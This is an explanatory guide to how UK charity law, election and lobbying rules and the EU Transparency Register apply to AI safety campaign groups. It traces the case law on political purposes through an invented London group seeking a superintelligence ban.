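# UK charity law, election and lobbying rules, and the EU Transparency Register as they apply to AI safety campaigning

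## The rules an AI campaign group meets in Britain and the EU

AI safety campaigning is organised work to persuade governments and the public to restrict advanced AI, usually because the campaigners believe it could escape human control. Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union has a law specific to it, so these groups come under the same rules as campaigners on housing, animal welfare or climate change. The rules are spread across charity law, electoral law, lobbying registers, advertising codes and conditions on donations. Each applies in different circumstances, and most have their own regulator, so a group can be subject to some of them and not others.

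This campaigning produced a bill in Parliament in September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans. ControlAI, a non-profit, supplied the text and says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that the bill would prohibit developing AI systems that could seriously damage national security by circumventing or disabling human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

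The bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it, not the government, and few such bills become law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. In a campaign like this one, different rules apply to the organisation's purpose, its spending near an election, its meetings with ministers, its adverts and its donors.

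### The campaigners

ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, which it defines in *Superintelligent AI* as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Since November 2024 it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the UK, Canada and Germany.

PauseAI asks for a global pause on AI development under an international agency, which would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account by the British group's organiser, describes PauseAI as a federation in which PauseAI Global coordinates national groups in the UK, France, Germany and elsewhere, while PauseAI US runs independently.

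The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit with a California address, organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's two priorities in Europe are the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons, according to its *About us*.

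Their methods differ, and most of the rules apply to particular methods. ControlAI works closely with Parliament and has advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. It also offers the public an online tool for writing to their MPs. PauseAI UK relies more on volunteers and street protests. In February 2026 it co-organised a march of about 300 people past the offices of AI companies in King's Cross, London. It also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

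The groups also campaign across borders. PauseAI UK arranged a conference in the European Parliament in the same month as the King's Cross march. On 1 November 2026 the German group gathered about 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate to demand an international agreement, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Three weeks later hundreds marched in London with PauseAI UK, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

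### The rules and their regulators

A charity in England and Wales must have only purposes that the law counts as charitable, and it must serve the public benefit. Changing the law is not a charitable purpose, but a charity may campaign for a change in the law to further a purpose that is. The Charity Commission regulates charities, keeps the register of them, and can investigate their trustees, the people legally responsible for running them. Its *Political activity and campaigning by charities* defines political activity broadly. The definition includes attempts to influence a local council, a foreign government, a regulator or the United Nations, so a London charity would be engaging in political activity whether it lobbied in Brussels or Westminster.

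The Charity Commission regulates charities only in England and Wales. Scotland has the Office of the Scottish Charity Regulator (OSCR), and Northern Ireland has its own Charity Commission. Each of the three regulators has its own register and legislation. The EU has no general charity status. Each member state decides which bodies receive tax relief and on what terms.

Electoral law covers money that charities, companies and informal groups spend on campaigning before an election. *About us* describes the regulator, the Electoral Commission, as the independent body that oversees elections and regulates political finance in the UK. An organisation that campaigns around elections without standing candidates is a non-party campaigner. It must register with the Commission if it spends more than a set amount on certain kinds of campaigning during the regulated period, normally the 12 months before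 a general election.

These duties apply in addition to charity law, as *Charity campaigning in a general election period* makes clear. A charity that has satisfied the Charity Commission may still have to register with the Electoral Commission, but often it will not. In *When does electoral law apply to charities?* (2025), OSCR tells Scottish charities that in many cases the main statute, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, will not apply to their campaigning. In the EU, member states mostly decide spending limits, even for European Parliament elections.

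Lobbying registers cover contact with people in power, and Britain and the EU approach them differently. The British register dates from an Act of 2014. The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, who runs it, describes its aim in *About us* as openness about those who lobby ministers and permanent secretaries (the civil servants who head government departments) on behalf of a third party. Under this scheme, someone is a consultant lobbyist only if a client pays them to contact a minister or permanent secretary.

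The EU Transparency Register is a public database that the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments) and the European Commission run together. It lists interest representatives, the EU's term for anyone whose activities aim to influence EU policy or decisions. The register's *Guidelines* include meetings with officials, position papers, open letters, opinion polls, research and grassroots campaigns among these activities. The term covers groups that lobby for their own cause as well as hired consultants, whatever their legal form, size or location.

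The register's Secretariat checks applications, monitors the quality of entries and can remove organisations that break the code of conduct. Registration is voluntary in principle, but some kinds of access require it. For example, members of the European Commission and their private offices may meet only registered interest representatives.

Member states make their own lobbying rules for their parliaments and governments, so an entry in the EU register does not cover lobbying there. Germany has a register for anyone seeking to influence the federal government or the Bundestag, its parliament. The Future of Life Institute appears in both registers. It gives an EU register number on its website, and its German entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), goes back to January 2022. The German entry records occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, especially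 members of the Bundestag, and one concrete legislative aim, a treaty on autonomy in weapons systems. Member states may also require EU registration for contact with their permanent representations, their missions to the EU in Brussels.

Several bodies regulate advertising. The Charity Commission reminds trustees that advertising law and the law of libel and slander apply to their political work, but other bodies enforce advertising law. The Advertising Standards Authority, funded by a levy on advertisers, handles complaints about most adverts in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is responsible for television and radio. The Electoral Commission deals with imprints, which state who published campaign material and on whose behalf. In the EU, a 2024 regulation sets common rules for political advertising, and authorities in each member state enforce them.

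Almost all of these regimes include rules about donors. British electoral law lets campaigners accept money for regulated spending only from certain sources, called permissible donors. Tax law determines whether a donor gets relief on a gift. Lobbying registers can make a donor's name public even when the organisation is based on another continent. For example, the German lobbying register entry for the Future of Life Institute, a Californian organisation, shows about €38.5 million in gifts for 2025, almost all of it an unrestricted donation from the Lightcone Foundation.

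### Legal forms and tax statuses

Several labels sound alike, but some refer to a kind of legal entity and others to a tax category, and an organisation can have one of each.

A company limited by guarantee is the usual British form for a non-profit. Its members hold no shares and instead promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Such a company is a charity only if its purposes qualify. A charity can reclaim basic-rate income tax on gifts from UK taxpayers through Gift Aid. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in the UK, as it explains in *About Us*, and has a separate American arm.

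PauseAI Global is a stichting, a Dutch foundation without members or shareholders, whose board pursues the purpose laid down in the founding deed. Its legal name is Stichting PauseAI. It also holds ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for public-benefit organisations, which makes gifts deductible for Dutch taxpayers. PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* lists the conditions: the body must serve the public interest, have no profit motive and publish certain information about itself. The same page contains a policy plan for 2026 that includes organising protests and teaching volunteers to be more effective advocates. National groups in the federation typically have their own legal entities, according to PauseAI, so the Dutch status does not pass to the British group.

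European federations and campaign bodies with a seat in Brussels often take the form of a Belgian international non-profit association (AISBL, from its French initials). An AISBL must have a non-profit purpose of international benefit, and it acquires legal personality by royal decree. A foreign group that wants a Belgian office also has other options.

The terms 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) come from the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity under US tax law. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only to a limited extent. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation, which may lobby for its cause without limit but cannot offer donors that deduction. The Future of Life Institute appears in the German register as a 501(c)(3), while ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4). Neither category directly affects an organisation's status in Britain or the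 EU. The categories matter there chiefly because an American foundation's own tax status limits what it can fund abroad.

### An invented group in London

An invented organisation makes it easier to trace a rule from its trigger to its consequences, because real organisations have already made their choices and outsiders see only part of their accounts.

Suppose a campaign group has its office and staff in London and a budget of £1 million a year. One US foundation gives £600,000, one individual gives £150,000, and members of the public give the remaining £250,000 in small donations. The group's budget is about ten times that of PauseAI UK, which costs around £100,000 a year to run, but far smaller than the Future of Life Institute's. The group depends heavily on a single American funder, but has enough small donors to claim a public following.

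The group wants Parliament to pass a statute banning superintelligence, and says so on its website. Its staff brief MPs in person and give them draft amendments. It buys social media adverts that explain what it sees as the danger and urge people to write to their MP. Within a year it plans to open a small office in Brussels to seek a similar ban in EU law. It supports no party and puts up no candidates. It has no paying clients and lobbies only for its own cause. Its founders have not yet chosen a legal form.

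## Why a body with a political purpose cannot be a charity

The invented London group cannot be a charity while it exists to obtain a statute banning superintelligence, so it cannot claim the Gift Aid that would otherwise add to the £250,000 a year it receives from the public. English judges developed the rule against political purposes in a handful of twentieth-century cases, and several later judges and scholars think the reasoning was poor.

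### The two conditions in the Charities Act

Under section 2 of the Charities Act 2011, a charitable purpose in England and Wales must fall within a list in section 3 and be for the public benefit.

The list has 13 descriptions, including the advancement of education, science, human rights, and health or the saving of lives. The last is a catch-all for other purposes that charity law already recognised and purposes analogous to them. In *Charitable purposes* (2013), the Charity Commission explains that each description is a heading that covers many different purposes. An AI group can therefore fairly easily find a heading that suits it.

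The public benefit requirement is harder to meet. Judges used to presume that education, religion and the relief of poverty benefited the public unless someone showed otherwise. Section 4 of the Act now forbids that presumption. It also gives "public benefit" the meaning it has in charity law, which consists mostly of judges' decisions. This preserves the rule against political purposes, because judges had already decided that nobody can show a court that changing the law would benefit the public.

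Every purpose of a charity must be charitable, according to the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (last updated in 2022), so a single political purpose disqualifies a body whose other purposes are all charitable. Political purposes include seeking or opposing a change in the law, at home or abroad. The rule applies to what a body exists to do, so a charity may still campaign as a means to a charitable purpose.

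### How the judges made the rule

The rule's modern form comes from *Bowman v Secular Society*, a dispute over a will. Charles Bowman left the residue of his estate to the Secular Society, a company limited by guarantee whose objects included ending state support for religion, making marriage a purely civil contract and repealing Sunday observance laws. His next of kin argued that the gift was void because the society's objects were unlawful. The House of Lords (1917), then the highest court, upheld the gift by four to one. Lord Parker reasoned that a company, like a person, can take a gift outright, and that this was enough to decide the appeal.

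He nevertheless considered what would have happened if the society had held the money on trust. The trust would have failed, he said, because a trust for a public purpose must be charitable and most of the society's aims were "purely political objects". Anyone was free to promote a change in the law by lawful means, but the court had "no means of judging" whether the change would benefit the public, so it could not call a gift for that end charitable. This passage did not bind later courts because the result of the case did not depend on it. The Secular Society kept the money, and a campaigning company that is not a charity can still accept gifts and legacies.

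Lord Parker also said that the courts had always refused to treat political objects as charitable. Stephen Kós, then president of New Zealand's Court of Appeal, disputes this in *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking* (2020). He points out that nineteenth-century law recognised William Wilberforce's Anti-Slavery Society as charitable, along with societies for penal reform, temperance laws and the abolition of vivisection.

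The anti-vivisectionists lost charitable status in the case that made Lord Parker's remark binding. The National Anti-Vivisection Society had claimed exemption from income tax on about £2,877 of investment income. The tax commissioners who first heard the claim found that the society's main object was to abolish all experiments on living animals. It wanted Parliament to repeal the Cruelty to Animals Act 1876, which allowed experiments under licence, and to enact a complete ban. The commissioners also found conclusive proof that animal experiments had produced many valuable cures, and concluded that the society's object was "gravely injurious" to the public. They allowed the exemption only because they felt bound by an 1895 decision in the society's favour.

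The higher courts reversed them. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947), which lawyers usually cite by the 1948 volume of law reports, the House of Lords ruled against the society on two grounds, as Radan explains in *Antivivisection and Charity*. The society's objectives were political, and the harm to medical research outweighed any benefit from abolishing vivisection. Lord Porter dissented. He could not accept that the campaigns against slavery or against the use of boys as chimney sweeps were charitable only until their supporters asked for legislation.

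In 1977 Amnesty International set up a trust for the parts of its work that it thought might qualify as charitable, including work to abolish torture and research into whether governments observed human rights. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), Mr Justice Slade accepted that a trust to relieve human suffering could be charitable, but not if any of its main objects was political. He held that the research, with publication of its results, could be charitable by itself, but the trust as a whole failed because it also aimed to change laws and government decisions.

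Slade also listed the aims that make a trust political. Kós summarises them as furthering the interests of a particular party, and changing the law or reversing government policy, whether at home or abroad. Slade gave an additional reason for excluding trusts that campaign against another state's laws, which is that such a campaign might damage Britain's relations with that state and a court has no satisfactory way to assess the risk.

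In Southwood v Attorney-General, the High Court upheld the Charity Commissioners' refusal to register the Project on Demilitarisation (Prodem), a body that did not ask for any particular law. Peter Southwood and a fellow trustee had set up Prodem in 1994 with the stated object of educating the public about militarism and disarmament. Its papers showed that it meant to question new forms of militarism in the West and to propose policies for disarmament and for moving military resources to civilian use.

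The Court of Appeal dismissed the trustees' appeal in June 2000. According to the Law Gazette's *Southwood and Another v Attorney-General* (2000), the judges found that the trustees intended to educate the public in their own views that militarism was evil, disarmament was necessary and NATO should be curtailed. The judges accepted that peace is generally preferable to war, but they could not decide whether promoting one view of how to secure it over another was for the public benefit, and said that trying to decide would usurp the role of government. *Southwood* therefore extended the rule from bodies that seek a change in the law to educational bodies that promote one side of a policy dispute.

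Later decisions have taken the same approach. *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney General and others* (2008), a High Court case, concerned a league that had campaigned for a ban on performing animals. Preventing cruelty to animals was by then on the statutory list of charitable purposes, but the league still did not qualify as a charity because a significant part of its object was to have a practice banned by law. In 2025 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals from the Charity Commission, upheld the Commission's refusal to register the IFTCC. LexisNexis, in *IFTCC v Charity Commission* (2025), concludes that trying to persuade people to adopt a body's doctrine counts against its claim to be educational.

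### The courts' argument, step by step

The judges reasoned that a court can recognise a purpose as charitable only if it can find that the purpose benefits the public. A court has no means of judging whether a proposed change in the law would do so, and it must assume that the law is right as it stands. Even if the evidence favoured a change, the decision would belong to the legislature, and a court that took a view would usurp the legislature's function. The Charity Commission set out this reasoning in *The Human Dignity Trust* (2013), its decision refusing to register a human rights body.

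The claim that courts cannot judge such questions is hard to reconcile with the anti-vivisection case. The tax commissioners heard a great deal of evidence and firmly concluded that a ban would harm medicine, and the House of Lords treated that harm as a reason to reject the society. If a tribunal can find that one ban would hurt the public, it is hard to see why it could never find that another would help. Slade's account in McGovern was more qualified: he said that some purposes are so plainly beneficial that asking for evidence would be absurd, while the benefit of others is impossible to prove either way. This supports refusing charitable status to some campaigns for legal change, but the rule excludes all of them. Kós finds it remarkable that a court declined to say whether a campaign to abolish torture benefits the public.

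A ban on superintelligence illustrates the judges' point better than the example of torture does. Its benefit depends on how likely humans are to lose control of such systems, whether other countries would adopt and enforce the same ban, and how much medical and economic progress it would delay. Experts disagree about all three. A tribunal would have to settle them on the evidence of one applicant and one regulator and, unlike a government, could not commission research or consult the public.

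The assumption that existing law is right is the weakest part of the argument. Judges have said that the law would "stultify itself" by treating its own alteration as a public benefit, reasoning that Kós calls mystifying. Parliament changes the law constantly, and the state pays law commissions to recommend improvements. The assumption also implies that a society formed to defend existing law would benefit the public and should qualify as a charity, yet the Charity Commission treats opposing a change in the law as equally political. The assumption does not explain the rule on foreign law either, since an English court has no reason to presume that another country's laws are right.

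The point about the legislature is stronger. The courts may have to administer a charitable trust as a last resort, for example if no trustees are able to act, and a judge could then have to decide how best to campaign for an Act of Parliament. But this point is also open to objection, because a court that recognises a charity does not enact the charity's proposals.

Another defence of the rule is that charitable status brings tax relief, so without the rule the public would help to pay for campaigns that many taxpayers oppose. The judges did not rest their decisions on this argument. Kós mentions the cost, although he welcomes the rule's abandonment elsewhere. Michell, in *The Political Purposes Doctrine in Canadian Charities Law*, calls both the theoretical and practical bases of the rule suspect. Critics also say that the rule favours the status quo in practice, because bodies content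 with the present law seldom need to ask for legislation.

These criticisms have not changed the law in England and Wales. The anti-vivisection decision binds the Charity Commission and the tribunals. Only Parliament or the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, could remove the rule.

### Australia and New Zealand

Kós describes two decisions in which courts in countries that inherited the English rule abandoned it, for different reasons. Aid/Watch, an Australian group, campaigned for more effective foreign aid, and also did research and delivered some aid. In 2010 a majority of the High Court of Australia held that it was a charity. They reasoned that Australia's constitution depends on communication between voters, legislators and the government, so public debate about policy is itself beneficial. Aid/Watch had generated debate about how to relieve poverty,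 and the court did not have to decide whether its proposals were right.

This reasoning avoids the problem that troubled Lord Parker, because a judge can value the debate without judging the law that the campaigners want. The majority did not decide whether debate would be enough for causes outside the traditional categories of poverty, education and religion. Justice Kiefel also rejected the blanket rule, but she dissented because she thought Aid/Watch had merely asserted its views and had not shown that they benefited the public.

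New Zealand's Supreme Court preferred Kiefel's approach in the Greenpeace case of 2014. The majority held that advocacy can be charitable, depending on the end sought, the means used and the manner of the campaign. They expected advocacy for a cause to fail this test often, perhaps in most cases, because its public benefit would be too hard to establish. Two dissenting judges thought New Zealand's charities statute had preserved the old exclusion. The court sent Greenpeace's application back to the registration board, which refused it again. On appeal, the New Zealand High Court held that speaking up for the environment against competing interests was charitable in itself, and that Greenpeace did not have to prove its particular views correct. By then Greenpeace had removed peace and nuclear disarmament from its purposes.

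A group seeking a ban on superintelligence could not be sure of success under either approach. In Australia, its case would depend on a question that the Aid/Watch majority left open. In New Zealand, it might have to prove that the ban itself would benefit the public, a question English courts refuse to consider.

### The Human Dignity Trust

An English tribunal has avoided applying the rule without rejecting it. The Human Dignity Trust challenges laws that criminalise consensual sex between adults of the same sex, by providing legal help in countries that have such laws and supporting cases before international courts. The Charity Commission refused to register it in 2013, mainly because it thought the trust had the political purpose of changing foreign law. The trust answered that it was enforcing rights already guaranteed by those countries' constitutions or by treaties they had accepted.

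In *Human Dignity Trust v Charity Commission* (2014), the First-tier Tribunal (Charity) agreed with the trust and ordered the Commission to register it. The judges held that the trust's purposes were to promote human rights and the sound administration of the law, and that litigation was a means to those ends. They distinguished *McGovern* because the trust worked in legal systems where a constitution ranks above ordinary legislation and courts have a legitimate role in resolving conflicts between the two. A court that strikes down a criminal law in such a system is applying the country's higher law, so the trust has not sought to change the law. The tribunal also heard expert evidence that these criminal laws seriously breached international human rights law.

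The decision is confined to its facts and sets no precedent, and it would do little to help the London group even if it did. The trust could point to an existing right that courts were able to enforce, whereas the group wants Parliament to create a new prohibition. British courts also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A body that went to court to make AI companies obey existing legal duties would have a better claim to charitable status, since the Commission does not treat seeking compliance with existing law as political activity.

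### Four ways to draft the purpose

The group's founders might consider four wordings for its purpose. The assessments of them here are analysis, drawn from comparison with the decided cases.

The wording "to secure a statutory ban on superintelligence" would almost certainly fail, because the anti-vivisection society and the league against performing animals also sought to have a practice prohibited by statute. In its guidance, the Charity Commission says it would refuse to register a body set up to protect life by preventing all abortions, because only a change in the law could achieve that purpose. Strong evidence about the dangers of AI would not help, because the rule prevents the court from weighing the benefits of the proposed law. Asking for an international treaty instead would not help either, because the rule also covers the policies of foreign governments.

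The purpose "to educate the public about AI risk" could be charitable or not, depending on what the group teaches. In Southwood, the closest precedent, the judges accepted that peace is generally better than war, so an educational charity could presumably start from the view that humans should keep control of powerful AI. Prodem failed because it promoted one disputed route to peace. A group that taught the public that only a ban can keep AI under control would likewise be promoting one disputed route to that goal.

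The Court of Appeal held in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986) that a gift to support conferences was charitable. The conferences dealt with recognised academic subjects, brought in participants with expertise, and proceeded by an exchange of views. An AI course could follow this model by explaining why some researchers fear a loss of control and others do not, and by comparing a ban with other responses such as licensing, safety standards and liability for developers. It would not have to give every opinion equal time, but students would need to be able to reach their own conclusions.

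Neutrally worded purposes would not protect a group whose work was one-sided. When the Charity Commission considered Concordis International, a peace-building body, it reviewed the body's activities and three of its publications to establish its real purposes. The London group's adverts describe a danger and urge people to write to their MP, and its website calls for a ban. If the group applied to register as an educational charity while continuing that work, the Commission would probably conclude that the group's real purpose was to secure the ban.

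"To advance research into AI safety" is the wording most likely to qualify as charitable. Research can advance both education and science, and in McGovern, Slade J accepted research into human rights as a charitable purpose even though Amnesty's cause was political. The group would need to publish useful results, as that judgment suggests, and its researchers would have to be free to reach findings that weakened the case for a ban. Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour would easily fit this purpose, but a series of papers commissioned to support a draft bill would not. The founders would also have to show that the research benefited the public and not mainly the companies whose products were tested.

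The purpose "to protect human life from technological disaster" has a fair chance of being accepted as charitable, but it is riskier than a research purpose. Saving lives is on the statutory list, and the wording does not require a change in the law. A group could pursue the purpose by developing safety tests, training emergency planners or helping hospitals prepare for failures of automated systems. Under its guidance, the Commission would reject a body formed to oppose a new runway but accept an environmental body that lobbies on airports as one part of wider work. The group would likewise need to do a range of work besides lobbying. If it only lobbied for a ban, its position would be close to that of the anti-abortion body, whose purpose was also to protect life.

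The phrase is also too broad. It could cover anything from a faulty dam to a bioweapon, and the Commission must be certain that everything done under it would be charitable. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, lost an appeal on a comparable point. According to Mondaq's *Charity Tribunal Releases Decision In Full Fact Appeal*, the tribunal thought that Full Fact's objects could be charitable, but could not say that its purposes were exclusively charitable because its work extended to any matter of public concern. The London group would do better to specify which kinds of disaster it would try to prevent, and how.

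The founders could not solve their difficulty by adopting all four purposes. Amnesty's trust failed even though its research purpose was acceptable, because other purposes in the same deed were political. If the group's governing document listed the ban alongside research, education and the protection of life, the Commission would have to refuse the whole application.

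## What a registered charity may do to change AI policy

Research into AI safety was the most promising purpose for the London group's founders, and the Charity Commission has registered at least two charities with similar purposes. Such a charity may lobby, including by briefing MPs, supporting a bill and asking its supporters to write to Parliament, provided that its trustees can show how the work serves its charitable purposes and that it stays out of party politics.

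### Two AI safety charities and their purposes

Safe AI London, also known as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), registered as a charity in January 2025. OpenCharities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists its two objects, or formal purposes. One is to advance education in AI safety by doing and supporting research, publishing useful results and contributing to public debate "in a broad and diverse way". The other is to protect the public's health and safety by helping people to develop, use, govern and regulate AI safely.

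The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research into how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its income was about £2.4 million in 2024, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*. Its objects, set out in the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, follow the same pattern: education and research, plus public safety through promoting the safe "use, development and regulation" of AI.

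Both charities' safety objects mention regulation, which brings them closer to politics than a pure research purpose would. But neither charity names a law it wants. Their stated purpose is public safety, which each could pursue even if Parliament never legislated on AI.

The safety objects probably also give the two charities more freedom to make recommendations, because one-sided persuasion, as in the Southwood case, does not count as education. Civil Society's *Charity Commission issues official warning to think tank over Brexit work* (2019) quotes Commission guidance that promoting a point of view may still further another charitable aim. A purely educational charity would therefore find it hard to justify a paper calling for compulsory safety tests, but Safe AI London could publish the same paper under its safety object if the evidence supported it.

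### How trustees should decide

The Commission's campaigning guidance, CC9, has been unchanged since November 2022 and has a shorter companion guide from October 2022. When the short guide appeared, a charity lawyer complained that it contradicted CC9, and the Commission replied that the rules were the same (Civil Society, *Charity Commission rejects concerns that it has changed campaigning rules*, 2022). Together, the two guides set out questions for trustees to answer before a campaign starts.

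Trustees need to know whether the planned work is political activity. In CC9 the Charity Commission distinguishes political activity from "campaigning", which it defines as raising awareness or pressing for people to obey existing law. A charity may campaign in this sense without limit if the work furthers its purposes. Pressure on a private company is not political activity either, so an AI charity could urge a developer for years to publish its safety tests without this counting towards the limit on political activity. Asking Parliament to make publication compulsory would be political activity.

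The work must also support the charity's own purpose. A charity for young people once paid to advertise an anti-war demonstration in a newspaper. The Commission considered this a breach of trust because the link to helping young people was too distant. The trustees accepted the finding and gave undertakings about the future. The Cooperative AI Foundation could comment on rules for AI agents that negotiate with one another, but it would struggle to connect a campaign about copyright to its purpose.

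Some governing documents restrict political work, so trustees should check theirs. A charity does not need an express power to campaign, although the Charity Commission thinks it sensible to include one if campaigning will be a major part of its work. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a policy on campaigns and political activity, according to the Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

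It is harder to judge whether a campaign is a good use of money. Trustees must have reasonable grounds for thinking that it will be effective. The Commission's checklist covers the campaign's cost, length and chance of success, and what else the charity could do to achieve the same result. Trustees should also be ready for the criticism that the change in the law was too unlikely. A charity that supported a ban on superintelligence would face this criticism, since the government has already rejected one. It could reply that the campaign had other measurable objectives. The Commission accepts that political activity can succeed by raising public awareness even if the law stays the same.

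Campaign material must be accurate and rest on good evidence. It may be emotive, and the Commission accepted emotive adverts in an animal welfare charity's long campaign for a ban on hunting with dogs. A charity does not have to do research before it campaigns, but any research it commissions or endorses should use robust and objective methods. An AI charity's main difficulty is with predictions. It can document that prominent researchers fear human extinction from AI, but trustees would find it hard to defend a poster that says superintelligence will kill everyone by 2035, because nobody can know that.

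Trustees must weigh the benefits of a campaign against the risks to the charity's money, reputation and independence. The Commission wants them to know enough about their donors to notice an ulterior motive. This matters for a charity that depends on one or two large funders, especially if one of them owns shares in AI companies. Trustees must also prevent a founder or employee from using the charity to express personal political views.

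The Charity Commission judges all these decisions fairly leniently. Under its short guide, it asks whether the decision was within the range a reasonable board could have made, given what the trustees knew or could have found out at the time. It recommends written records. For a contested campaign, a dated minute giving the reasons and the alternatives considered is probably a board's best protection.

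### A limit without a percentage

Under CC9, political activity must not become a charity's "continuing and sole activity". The Commission sets no maximum share of income, spending or staff time. A charity may put all its resources into political activity for a period if its trustees have considered the other methods available and concluded that political activity is currently the most effective.

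In one example the Commission regards as acceptable, the trustees of a long-established charity that exists to preserve an English village devote all its resources to opposing a large development that the local council is about to approve. They do not know how long the campaign will last, but they have considered the risks and will regularly review the decision.

The law sets no percentage cap on political activity. This allows the village charity's campaign, but it gives other charities no safe figure to rely on. Under a cap of 20% of spending, a charity with a budget of £1 million would know it could spend £200,000 on political activity, but the village charity would break the rule however good its reasons. Without a cap, trustees have to ask whether political activity has become the reason their charity exists. The answer depends on what else the charity does and on whether the campaign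 has a realistic end date. The Commission warns that a campaign without an end date could look like a political purpose and put charitable status in doubt.

New applicants have less room for political activity than established charities. The Commission says that an organisation wishing to campaign primarily through political activity could not become a charity, and "primarily" is a stricter test than "solely". Applicants also have little evidence of their purpose beyond their plans, while an established charity can point to years of other work. A group could not safely register, spend its first year campaigning on a bill and promise to begin research afterwards.

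### Balance in policy research

An educational charity can also break the rules by publishing a research report. The object of the Legatum Institute Foundation, a London think tank, was to educate the public about political, social and economic policy. In November 2017 its trade group published a paper on Brexit that started from a belief in free trade and called on the government to take specific steps in the negotiations.

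In *Legatum Institute Foundation* (2018), the Charity Commission found that Brexit was a proper subject for the charity and that a paper could examine it from a free-trade perspective. But the paper should have made clear that free trade was only one possible aim and explained, with balanced evidence, why it took that perspective. The Commission concluded that the trustees had "crossed a clear line" and told them to remove the paper from their website.

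The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, had similar trouble with *Plan A+*, a paper on trade after Brexit that it launched in September 2018. The same trade lawyer had worked on both papers. The Independent reported that *Plan A+* urged the prime minister, Theresa May, to abandon her negotiating plan, and that the Commission found it "not sufficiently balanced and neutral". In February 2019 the Commission published an official warning, which said that the IEA had explicitly tried to change government policy on a matter unrelated to its educational purpose. The IEA's chair objected that any research paper containing policy proposals might now be unacceptable.

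The Institute of Economic Affairs (2019) announced on 28 June that the Commission had withdrawn the warning, less than five months after issuing it, and had undertaken to remove it from the Commission's website. The IEA gave no reason for the withdrawal. The case is therefore weak authority for the view that an educational charity may not propose policies.

The Commission later took a more relaxed public position. Orlando Fraser, then its chair, wrote in the Commission's *Yes, political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024) that it would "rarely intervene" over allegations of political bias. Fraser expected research to be open-minded and conclusions not to be predetermined, but saw no breach in a think tank favouring left-of-centre or right-of-centre solutions. Civil Society's *Charity Commission chair rejects calls for think tanks to lose charity status* reports that Fraser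 also said the Commission's 2018 alert to think tanks no longer stood.

That same month the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal organisation, complained about the IEA on behalf of MPs from several parties and a former member of the Commission's board. Civil Society's *Regulator issues guidance to think tank and closes case* (2025) reports that the Commission at first declined to act, then opened a case in May 2025. The Commission examined how the trustees were managing perceptions of political bias, secretive funding and predetermined policy positions.

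The Charity Commission (2025) closed the case in November in a letter to the complainant. It had found that the IEA had changed its approach significantly since replacing its chair and director general in 2023, and it gave the trustees formal advice to carry out their plans to be more open and neutral. The IEA said that the Commission had dismissed the complaint. The Good Law Project replied that a regulator does not issue formal advice unless it is needed.

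After these cases, an AI charity can be fairly confident about publishing research that reaches a firm conclusion. A paper that compared licensing, developer liability and a ban, and then recommended licensing, would meet the Legatum standard if it treated the other options fairly. A paper that assumed a ban was needed and opened with instructions to ministers would not count as education, and the charity would need a public safety object to justify it.

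### Parties, elections and social media

A charity may support a policy that a party also supports, but it may not support the party itself. It can meet MPs, speak at party conferences and invite politicians to its events, but it should try to engage equally with all the major parties. If it always deals with only one, people may doubt its neutrality. The Charity Commission's *Charities and campaigning* (2026), a statement before that year's Welsh and local elections, reaffirmed the right to campaign. It said charities could criticise a party's policies passionately but should avoid attacks on character. The Commission also refused to get involved in complaints that "weaponise" charities' legitimate work.

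Extra guidance applies from the announcement of an election until polling day. The Charity Commission's *Charities, Elections and Referendums* allows a charity to continue its campaign, describe each party's policies and publish its own manifesto to persuade the parties. The charity may not explicitly compare its views with the parties' or try to influence how people vote. If a party asks to mention the charity in its manifesto, the charity must refuse.

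A charity must not support particular candidates, even if they come from several parties. An AI charity could ask every candidate in a constituency whether they support a ban on superintelligence and publish the answers to encourage debate, but it could not advise people to vote for those who said yes. The charity might also have to register with the Electoral Commission, depending on the content and cost of the published answers.

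In June 2014 the anti-poverty charity Oxfam tweeted a mock film poster for "The Perfect Storm", listing policies that it suggested were forcing more people into poverty. Oxfam explained that it had sent the tweet to publicise a forthcoming report on poverty. The regulator, the Charity Commission, accepted in its *Operational Case Report Oxfam* (2014) that Oxfam had not meant to be party political, but concluded that it should have done more to avoid the impression of bias, for example by making the link to the poverty report more obvious. Oxfam tightened its procedure for approving campaigns.

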